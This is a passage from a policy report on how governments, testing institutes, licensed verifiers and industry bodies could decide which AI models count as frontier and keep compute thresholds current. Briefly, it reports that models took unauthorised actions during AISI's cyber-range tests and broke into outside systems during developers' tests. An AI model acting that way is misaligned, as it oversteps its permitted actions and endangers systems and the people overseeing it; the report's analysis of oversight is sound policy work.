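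eWeek reported that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs across all the models in the exercise, and that 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. If AISI had been deciding whether to regulate Mythos 5, Anthropic could have argued that the test setup was partly to blame, since ordinary customers don't get the model without safeguards, and AISI would have had to rule on a complaint about its own work.

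To its credit, AISI publicly disclosed both the incident and the setup mistake in Zero Energy, and it investigated the incident and changed its procedures. But even an honest tester can be too lenient with a test it spent five months building. A separate appeals panel inside the institute would help, although its members would answer to the same chief executive. Leaving the final decision to another body would be more convincing, because that body would have no stake in defending the test.

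Staff who move between institutes and companies create another conflict of interest. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had run a research team at OpenAI. Staff with such ties could be too friendly to a former employer or too harsh on its competitors, and junior testers may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

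Few people outside the companies have the skills the institutes need, so a ban on hiring from industry would leave the institutes much weaker. Institutes can instead require staff to declare their interests, keep them away from cases involving recent employers and make them wait before joining a company they have assessed. These rules matter more for a body that makes binding decisions. An official who rules on a model should probably have no financial interest in any developer, while a tester whose results others can check can have looser limits.

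### How many models an institute could judge

An institute would also need the capacity to handle the caseload. In February 2024 Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty, an AI company that had contracts with AISI, told the *Guardian* that the institute should set standards for others to test against, because it could not test everything itself. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 developers, some of which have several models.

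Running a test can be cheap. Going by the median cost, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra used about $2,000 worth of computing, and AISI finished them in four days. Building the test, Zero Energy, took far longer, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI could still use it to check whether another model had reached the same level, which is enough for a law with a fixed threshold. But the test can no longer show which of the leading models is best at hacking, so a law that compared models with the current best would constantly need new ranges.

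AISI can also lose testing capacity suddenly. After the July accident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, after tightening control of internet access and adding real-time monitoring. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra became public during the pause. If AISI had been the only body that could designate models for their hacking ability, Britain would have had to wait or rely on OpenAI's own rating.

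A deciding body that could accept evidence from several testers would have been less exposed. It could have used Irregular's results or asked another country's institute for results, while being more cautious about evidence from a company that works with the developer. An institute that made the binding decision could do the same, but it might be reluctant to prefer an outsider's results to its own.

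### Proposals to put the institutes on a statutory footing

Governments can redirect or defund an institute that has no statute of its own, and both the British and American governments have changed their institutes' priorities since 2025. A government could also pressure a regulator, but a body that exists only by ministerial decision has less protection. If such a body decided which models count as frontier, developers would have reason to lobby whoever controlled its budget.

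In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the government would legislate to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body with its own leadership that ministers don't run day to day. He also promised to make developers' voluntary commitments on testing legally binding. AISI has not become an arm's-length body. Its web page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report on Zero Energy, still describes the institute as a research organisation within a government department.

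The American bill to establish the centre in law has got further. It has cleared a House committee, but no AI bill from the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The law would make the centre harder to close, though Congress could still cut its budget.

A statute or a budget would not by itself make an institute the decision-maker, because lawmakers would still have to create a regulated class and give the institute authority over it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, gives CAISI no role in classification. If Congress combined the two proposals, it could require the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary of Commerce to respond publicly to CAISI's recommendations, which would give CAISI influence without having it judge its own tests.

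A statute also can't fully protect an institute's independence if ministers can appoint and dismiss its head at will. Lawmakers could add a fixed term for the director, a right to publish results without approval and a duty to tell the legislature when the government overrules a recommendation. The right to publish would matter most for unreleased models, because outsiders have no other way to learn that a government has ignored a warning. Some results would have to stay secret because they could help attackers, but the institute could still publish its conclusion.

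### How the EU approves medicines

In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses the scientific evidence on a new medicine, and the European Commission makes the legal decision on whether the company can sell it. Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, a committee of experts from national agencies has up to 210 days to give an opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The company can ask for a re-examination, led by different committee members. The Commission normally decides within 67 days of the opinion, and must explain in detail if it plans to depart from the opinion. The company can then challenge the decision in court.

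The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab went through most of these steps. In July 2024, the committee advised against approval because it thought the benefits did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The company asked for a re-examination, and in November the committee recommended the drug for a narrower group of patients at lower risk. Before deciding, the Commission asked the committee in January 2025 to look at new safety information. The committee stood by its opinion, and the Commission approved the drug in April.

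Much of this could work for frontier models. An institute could test a model and publish an opinion on whether it counted as frontier, and testers who had not worked on the first assessment could lead any re-examination. A regulator or minister would then decide and explain any departure from the opinion. OpenAI could have used such a re-examination to challenge the faulty starting point in Zero Energy without asking the range's builders to overrule themselves.

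The comparison with medicines regulators is less helpful on burden of proof. A drug company must run trials and show that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks before selling it. Most frontier AI laws let developers release their models, so a regulator that wants to designate a model below the threshold has to make the case itself. It needs good testers more than a medicines regulator does, because no one else has to produce the evidence.

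Medicines regulators also have more time. The two stages can take 277 days, excluding pauses and any re-examination, and a drug's chemistry doesn't change in the meantime. A similar procedure for AI would have to finish within weeks, because a new model typically takes the lead after about seven weeks. AISI needed only four days to run its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, so it would be harder to make time for the developer's objections and the regulator's answer than for the testing.

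## Industry bodies, private verifiers and an international body as deciders

In EU medicines regulation, public bodies assess a drug and decide whether a company can sell it. For AI, private organisations or an international body could do either job. Developers and governments have twice avoided the decision by writing a set of promises that applied to whoever signed.

### Coverage by signature

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 apply to the 16 companies that signed them and four that joined later. Each company promised that it would publish, before the Paris summit of February 2025, a framework for managing severe risks. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published one by the end of 2025.

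Nobody checked whether the signatories had frontier models. Inflection AI signed two months after Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. DeepSeek did not sign, and eight months later it released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Governments had no way to bring DeepSeek under the commitments and no procedure for removing Inflection.

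Each signatory also decides for itself which of its models the promises cover, by comparing them with "the most advanced" ones.

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all three.

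| Company | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Signed | Signed |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign |
| Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) | Signed | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta therefore did much to write an agreement that was meant to restrain it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text.

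In December the six companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments are still voluntary.

If a start-up overtook all six companies, it could decline to sign. Even signatories face no stated penalty for failing to comply. In New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), French lawyer Eric Barbry asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He added, however, that companies can't just ignore such voluntary codes.

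American consumer law may give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines. A signatory that announced an audit and never commissioned one might face a case. But a company that made no promise would avoid that risk, which is a reason not to sign.

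### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. At the launch, the founders used "frontier" for models that would exceed existing capabilities, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Taken literally, this definition excluded every model then on the market, including the founders' own. The Forum now uses a much broader 12-month comparison for membership.

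In addition to a frontier model, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires published guidelines on evaluating and reducing risks, safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, support for outside research, and at least three years of funding. These requirements are reasonable for a group that shares safety practices, but they would exclude a reckless developer even if it had the world's best model. A regulator that used the membership list to identify frontier developers would therefore miss the reckless ones, which it most needs to find.

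Member companies fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. They have reasons to keep the definition wide, since each new member brings fees and expertise and accepts the same expectations about safety. But a narrower definition would make membership more prestigious and might make sensitive findings easier to share, because fewer competitors would see them.

If a law adopted the Forum's definition, members would have stronger reasons to manipulate it. They could widen it to impose duties on smaller competitors, which have less revenue to cover the cost, or narrow it to exempt their own cheaper models. For instance, shortening the comparison period from 12 months to six would exclude any model that outperforms the best models from a year ago but not those from six months ago.

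Something similar happened with American building standards. The National Fire Protection Association is a private body whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it voted on whether to allow plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the steel companies' actions.

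### A standards authority run by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another industry body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies would model it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information).

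FINRA's authority depends on government oversight. Federal law requires almost all brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, and a broker can appeal a penalty to the commission and then to the courts. An AI authority without a law requiring membership could classify its members' models, but it couldn't make anyone join or accept its decisions.

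Other companies may also object to their largest competitors setting the standards. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals from five large developers and notes resistance from competitors, advocates and governments. Congress could address some of these objections by requiring a federal agency to approve the authority's rules and hear appeals.

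### What a licensed verifier could do

Independent verifiers are licensed or accredited private organisations that assess developers' models or safety practices. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them, and each very large frontier developer would have to retain one. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says the developer would choose its own verifier. The verifier would report to the developer and the under secretary every six months.

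The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. According to the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, adequate precautions reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This is arguably harder to judge than whether a model is frontier, but the bill gives verifiers no role in classification. A developer would retain a verifier only after deciding for itself that it had a frontier model and met the size thresholds.

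If the law changed, verifiers could check developers' compute counts. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to training processes and to records of how a company allocates its computing power. The hypothetical company in the discussion of state laws used 1.07 × 10^26 operations, but it could have reported 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold, if its engineers had estimated that the chips ran at 45% of their peak speed when they actually ran at 50%. An auditor with the computing logs could correct that estimate.

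Licensed verifiers could also run benchmarks to help decide which models count as frontier. King proposes that a model should qualify through either its training compute or a high score on any one of several benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. Benchmark testing could bring model B, the hypothetical small model that hacks as well as the leading models, into the frontier class. But B's developer might have too little revenue to need a verifier under the bill, so the law would also have to require tests at companies that believe they are outside the class.

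The value of a verifier's certificate would depend on how much the verifier could inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception, but the third and fourth levels are not yet technically feasible. For now, a developer that hid part of a training run might well deceive its verifier.

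### Who pays, who licenses and who answers for mistakes

A verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to reach the finding the developer wants, which near the threshold is usually that the model is not frontier. The verifier could have the opposite incentive if it expected to be hired to assess the model once it was classified as frontier. The law could prevent this second incentive by barring whoever classifies a model from selling later assessments to its developer.

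A pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. In a two-year trial with 473 factories, the researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

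Regulators could assign verifiers to AI developers in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several ways to pay them, including through insurers, a pool managed by a regulator, or an industry levy, but recommends more research before choosing one. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so even a levy of 0.1% of that spending would raise at least $3.3 million a year from each. Three such developers would contribute about $10 million a year. Congress gave CAISI, the American testing centre, up to that much for fiscal 2026.

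Under the bill, the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that did biased or poor work. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Such a body might be better protected from the political pressure that has unsettled CAISI. Either way, the threat to revoke a licence would be weaker if there were few verifiers, because developers would struggle to replace one. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing frontier AI for outside organisations, including the government institutes.

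Losing its licence might also be a verifier's main risk if it made a mistake. The civil penalties that Trahan's office describes for this part of the bill apply to violations by developers. A verifier could not lawfully make material misrepresentations in a report, but that prohibition would not cover an honest mistake. If a verifier wrongly found that a model was not frontier and the model then caused serious harm, the victims would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

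A private verifier's liability for harm can be uncertain. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a private German company, certified its quality system. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by stating what checks a verifier must make and who must compensate victims if it doesn't make them.

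### The network of institutes

Governments created an international network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and renamed it the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and does not list China.

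The members test models together, partly to find out whether they get the same results. In the first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its general knowledge, its tendency to make up facts and its performance in different languages. In July 2025 nine members, not including the United States, announced a joint evaluation of AI agents.

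Joint tests could give countries a common basis for classification. If Japan and Canada got very different scores when testing the same model's hacking ability, neither could safely rely on its result to put the model in the regulated class. But the network can't classify models itself, and few of its members have the power to designate one, as the European Commission does. The network could still publish a joint opinion that a model was frontier and let each government decide how to respond.

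### Recognising another country's classification

Governments could go further and accept each other's classifications, which is called mutual recognition. For example, suppose Congress adopts the same threshold as the American states, 10^26 FLOP. Model A, another invented model, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would be below the American thresholds but above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

| Arrangement | Model A in the EU | Model A in the United States | What governments give up |
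|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | Covered | Not covered | Nothing |
| Both accept each other's test results | Covered | Not covered | Some control over testing |
| The United States accepts EU classifications | Covered | Covered | Congress's choice of threshold |
| The EU accepts American classifications | Not covered | Not covered | The EU's choice of threshold |

Sharing test results would save work without changing who decides. Suppose five countries each want to test the same model, and each test takes five of the developer's engineers four weeks. Separate tests would take 100 weeks of engineers' time, while a single test that all five countries accepted would take 20. Similarly, under a 2017 agreement, the EU and the United States can rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, while each still decides which drugs to approve.

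Accepting another country's classification would save more, because the developer would argue its case to only one authority. But if the EU accepted American classifications, every model between the two thresholds, not only model A, could leave the EU's regulated class. If the United States accepted European ones, Commission officials could impose duties on American companies that Congress had chosen not to regulate.

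As a compromise, a government could accept another country's designation unless it objected within, say, 30 days and gave reasons. It would keep the final decision but would need staff who could review the evidence quickly. The agreement would also have to settle whether the designation still applied elsewhere if a court in the first country cancelled it.

Secret designations would be especially hard for other jurisdictions to recognise. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a measure freezing the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, because the EU had not given him reasons or a chance to respond. If the European Commission copied an American designation based on the NSA's classified benchmark, the developer could make the same complaint.

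### An international list or a treaty body

Banking regulators already have an international list of named companies. The Financial Stability Board, whose members include central banks, finance ministries and regulators, publishes an annual list of banks whose failure could threaten the world's financial system. Officials score banks on their size, cross-border business and other indicators, and can then adjust the results using their judgement. The November 2025 list had 29 banks, five of them Chinese. The board can't bind any country, but national regulators require the listed banks to hold extra capital.

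Governments could do something similar for AI by agreeing on a scoring method, publishing a list of frontier models and letting each country attach its own duties. Getting the data would be harder than it is for banks, which already report much of the information to their supervisors in a standard form. Many AI developers don't publish their training compute, and an international body would need access to unreleased models to compare them.

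A treaty could create a body with binding powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, countries must declare certain plants that handle listed chemicals and allow international inspectors to visit them. An AI treaty could require countries to report large training runs and let an international body designate the resulting models as frontier. The treaty would have limited use without the United States and China, where the leading developers are based.

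The American government opposes this kind of arrangement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but they can use it without agreeing on which models are frontier. Trump said that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

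China is more open to international institutions, at least in principle. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, and it would have reason to worry that the United States would use evidence about China's best models to tighten export controls.

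Chinese and American laws are a further obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that China requires "important data" to stay in the country unless officials approve its transfer, while American export controls and investment reviews can block Chinese access to AI technology. It found no case in which a third party had tested a Chinese system before release. Foreign testers can examine China's many open-weight models, but only after their public release.

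Some governments want to go further than either country. On 21 September 2026, more than 20, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration supporting compulsory tests and outside reviews for leading models, according to New Vision. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France) signed. The signatories could still agree on a common list and require testing before a company sells a listed model in their markets. They would have little power over a model that an American or Chinese developer uses only internally.

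## Keeping the line up to date

Whichever body sets a compute threshold, someone will have to keep updating it. Developers use more computing power each year, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models that are far less capable than the best. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on advice to California's governor, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) expect any threshold to become obsolete and think it could cover too many models while also missing dangerous ones.

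### More models above the line

When President Biden's executive order set the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, according to *Legal Considerations*. Sixteen months later, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

Epoch AI has also identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and 22 more that might be. Its list ends in about mid-2025, so the total is now higher. Many of the figures are rough because developers often disclose too little, and Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model listed at 2 × 10^25 could easily be below the threshold.

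Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the most detailed forecast for the 10^26 threshold. It projects the size of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, and counts those above the threshold. The median projection is about 30 models by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off, and rises to 528 if investment booms and spreads to more developers.

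These figures cover only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many users or citations. Models built on the same large training run also count as one, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The total number of models above 10^26 could be much higher by 2030, when that much compute will be ordinary.

A high number of models above the line matters more in the EU, where the Commission deals with individual models, than in the American states, where a company can cover all its models with one safety framework. Epoch AI did not forecast the number of developers above the line, which matters more for the states than the number of models.

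The median projection assumes that the largest training run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. A threshold set at the compute of today's largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run's compute by spring 2028 and a hundredth by late 2029.

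### Less compute for the same capability

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. If it takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it takes:

*C* / *r*^*t*

A common estimate of *r* is about three, based on a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the study's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. With *r* rounded to three, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. Model B, the invented small model that hacks as well as the leaders, used almost exactly that much.

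More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and *b* measures the quality of its methods and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. But *k* differed a lot between the three families, so it is very uncertain, and the plausible saving ranges from none to fiftyfold.

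In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead researcher on that study, gave a best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is probably the best current figure for a regulator, because it allows for reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, which most estimates omit or only partly capture. It is still a judgement rather than a measurement. A higher estimate, for catching up with an existing capability, appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

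The rate matters for lawmaking because American agencies write rules slowly. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. The table assumes that an agency picks the right threshold on the day it starts work and does not revise it before the rule takes effect.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years for what takes 10^26 today | Error in a rule that takes 1.5 years | Error in a rule that takes 3.5 years |
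|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 times | 11 times |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 5 times | 47 times |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 times | 530 times |
| Tenfold | 10^23 | 32 times | 3,200 times |

The largest numbers deserve some suspicion. Ho points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released nearly six years earlier, and that the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain, and tuning for benchmarks may exaggerate it.

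Small developers may also miss out on some of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from a few innovations that save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a 2.23-fold improvement a year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. If the paper's finding is right, small training runs benefit less than the averages suggest, and dangerous models will take longer to appear far below the threshold. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

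Even the twofold rate would make a fixed threshold eight times too high after three years. Developers also differ at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute developers needed to reach the same capability differed by up to 61-fold. If one company needs 10^26 FLOP, the most efficient might need only 1.6 × 10^24, so no compute threshold matches a single level of capability.

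### Up or down?

How an official should update the threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the leading models, it should rise about fivefold a year, in line with the largest training runs. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability should instead fall by a factor of three a year, or perhaps ten. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 1.25 × 10^28 under the first policy and 3.7 × 10^24 or less under the second, a difference of more than 3,000-fold.

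*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. It adds that regulating by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

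Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements. Keeping up with the state of the art is a reason to raise the threshold, while algorithmic improvements are usually a reason to lower it.

A law could avoid the contradiction by raising its compute threshold as the frontier advances and covering models like B through a separate capability test. Arnold and Bernardo recommend combining the two. The capability test would need updating too, though less often. A hacking skill that is alarming today may matter less once defenders have fixed the security holes it exploits.

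### Who is allowed to move it

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Procedure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Either | A new statute | 10^26 |
| California's SB 1047 | The Government Operations Agency | Either | Yearly regulations, from 2027 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Either | A delegated act | 10^25 |
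| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | A rule, after public comment | Not law |

California's legislature kept the power to change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General do this by regulation. According to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed that provision and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations.

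The California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three favour a numerical threshold over a capability test. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the purposes of California's law.

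The department's instructions are to keep the term "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold. The legislature left dangerous models that are behind the frontier to future legislation. But if California alone changed its threshold, it would no longer match those of New York and Illinois.

The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. As of August, the register entry for these reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed. On 18 November the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in a press release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the threshold in force is still 10^26.

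SB 1047 would have given an agency more power. Under its final text, from 2027 the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold and a separate one for fine-tuning. If the agency had missed its first deadline, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until it acted. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* confirms that the agency was to update the definition every year. The bill's text contradicts Arnold and Bernardo, who wrote that the final draft had no updating mechanism except for inflation.

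The agency could not have changed SB 1047's other condition, that training cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar of purchase price has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If renting the same computing power became cheaper at the same rate, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $30 million three years later. Lowering the compute threshold would not have brought a dangerous model under the bill if it cost less than $100 million to train.

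In his veto message on SB 1047, Governor Newsom said that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to the California State Assembly analysis. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, is slower to update than SB 1047 would have been. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports SB 53's limited scope, says the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

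The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, a measure that fills in or amends non-essential parts of an EU law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments meet, then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months, and an objection from either blocks the change. The Commission can use the same procedure to revise the Annex XIII criteria for designating models below the threshold. Article 51 sets no timetable or formula for updating the threshold, and the Commission has not yet changed it despite calls from experts and governments.

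The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. A summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says any increase should be calibrated to reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The limit protects small companies from an official who wants to regulate more of them. The under secretary could remove large, ordinary models from the class by raising the thresholds, but only Congress could bring in a model like B. The bill gives the under secretary 180 days to write several other rules but sets no deadline for reviewing the thresholds.

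### Limits on American agencies

If Congress gave a federal agency the job, the agency would normally have to publish a proposal, take and respond to public comments, publish the final rule, and wait at least 30 days before it took effect. For economically significant rules, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier put the whole process at six months to more than four years, though a small change to a definition might take less time.

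An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department's export-control arm waived the usual waiting period for a rule on selling AI chips to China. For decades the Department of Agriculture used the exception to set weekly limits on sales of some crops, because it couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. An AI regulator could argue that new models are similarly hard to predict. That argument would be stronger after an unexpected breakthrough than for a routine yearly update, which the agency could have started earlier. Congress could remove doubt about whether the exception applies by setting a short deadline or letting the agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards.

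The courts limit what an agency can put in the rule. *Chevron* deference, which decided the electric-motor case, ended in 2024, so an agency's definition is now safest if Congress has expressly told the agency to write one. But *Legal Considerations* warns that a narrow instruction may not be enough. An agency authorized to update a compute threshold could lower it from 10^26 to 10^25, but might not be able to add a hacking test.

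Training compute could become obsolete as a way to identify frontier models, as an earlier measure of computing power did for export controls. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

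With a broad instruction, the risk is instead that a court finds the agency has exceeded its authority. Under the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for frontier models. Ten years later, a new kind of AI reaches leading capabilities with little compute, and the agency adds a capability threshold to cover it. A court could rule that Congress had not clearly authorised this expansion.

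The *nondelegation doctrine*, which bars Congress from handing over its power to make laws, is a smaller obstacle. Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one in just two decisions, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, but the court kept the existing one in 2025 when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Congress could guard against challenges under both doctrines by stating the purpose of the class and listing the measures the agency may use, such as compute and capability tests.

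An agency also can't avoid rulemaking by relying on an outside body to keep the definition current. Federal regulations can adopt a private standard, but only a specific version of it. If an agency adopted the Frontier Model Forum's definition, later changes by the Forum would have no legal effect until the agency wrote a new rule. Congress has more freedom to rely on private standards. Its definition of a "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published reference work, and it required the consumer safety regulator to add future revisions of an industry toy standard to its rules.

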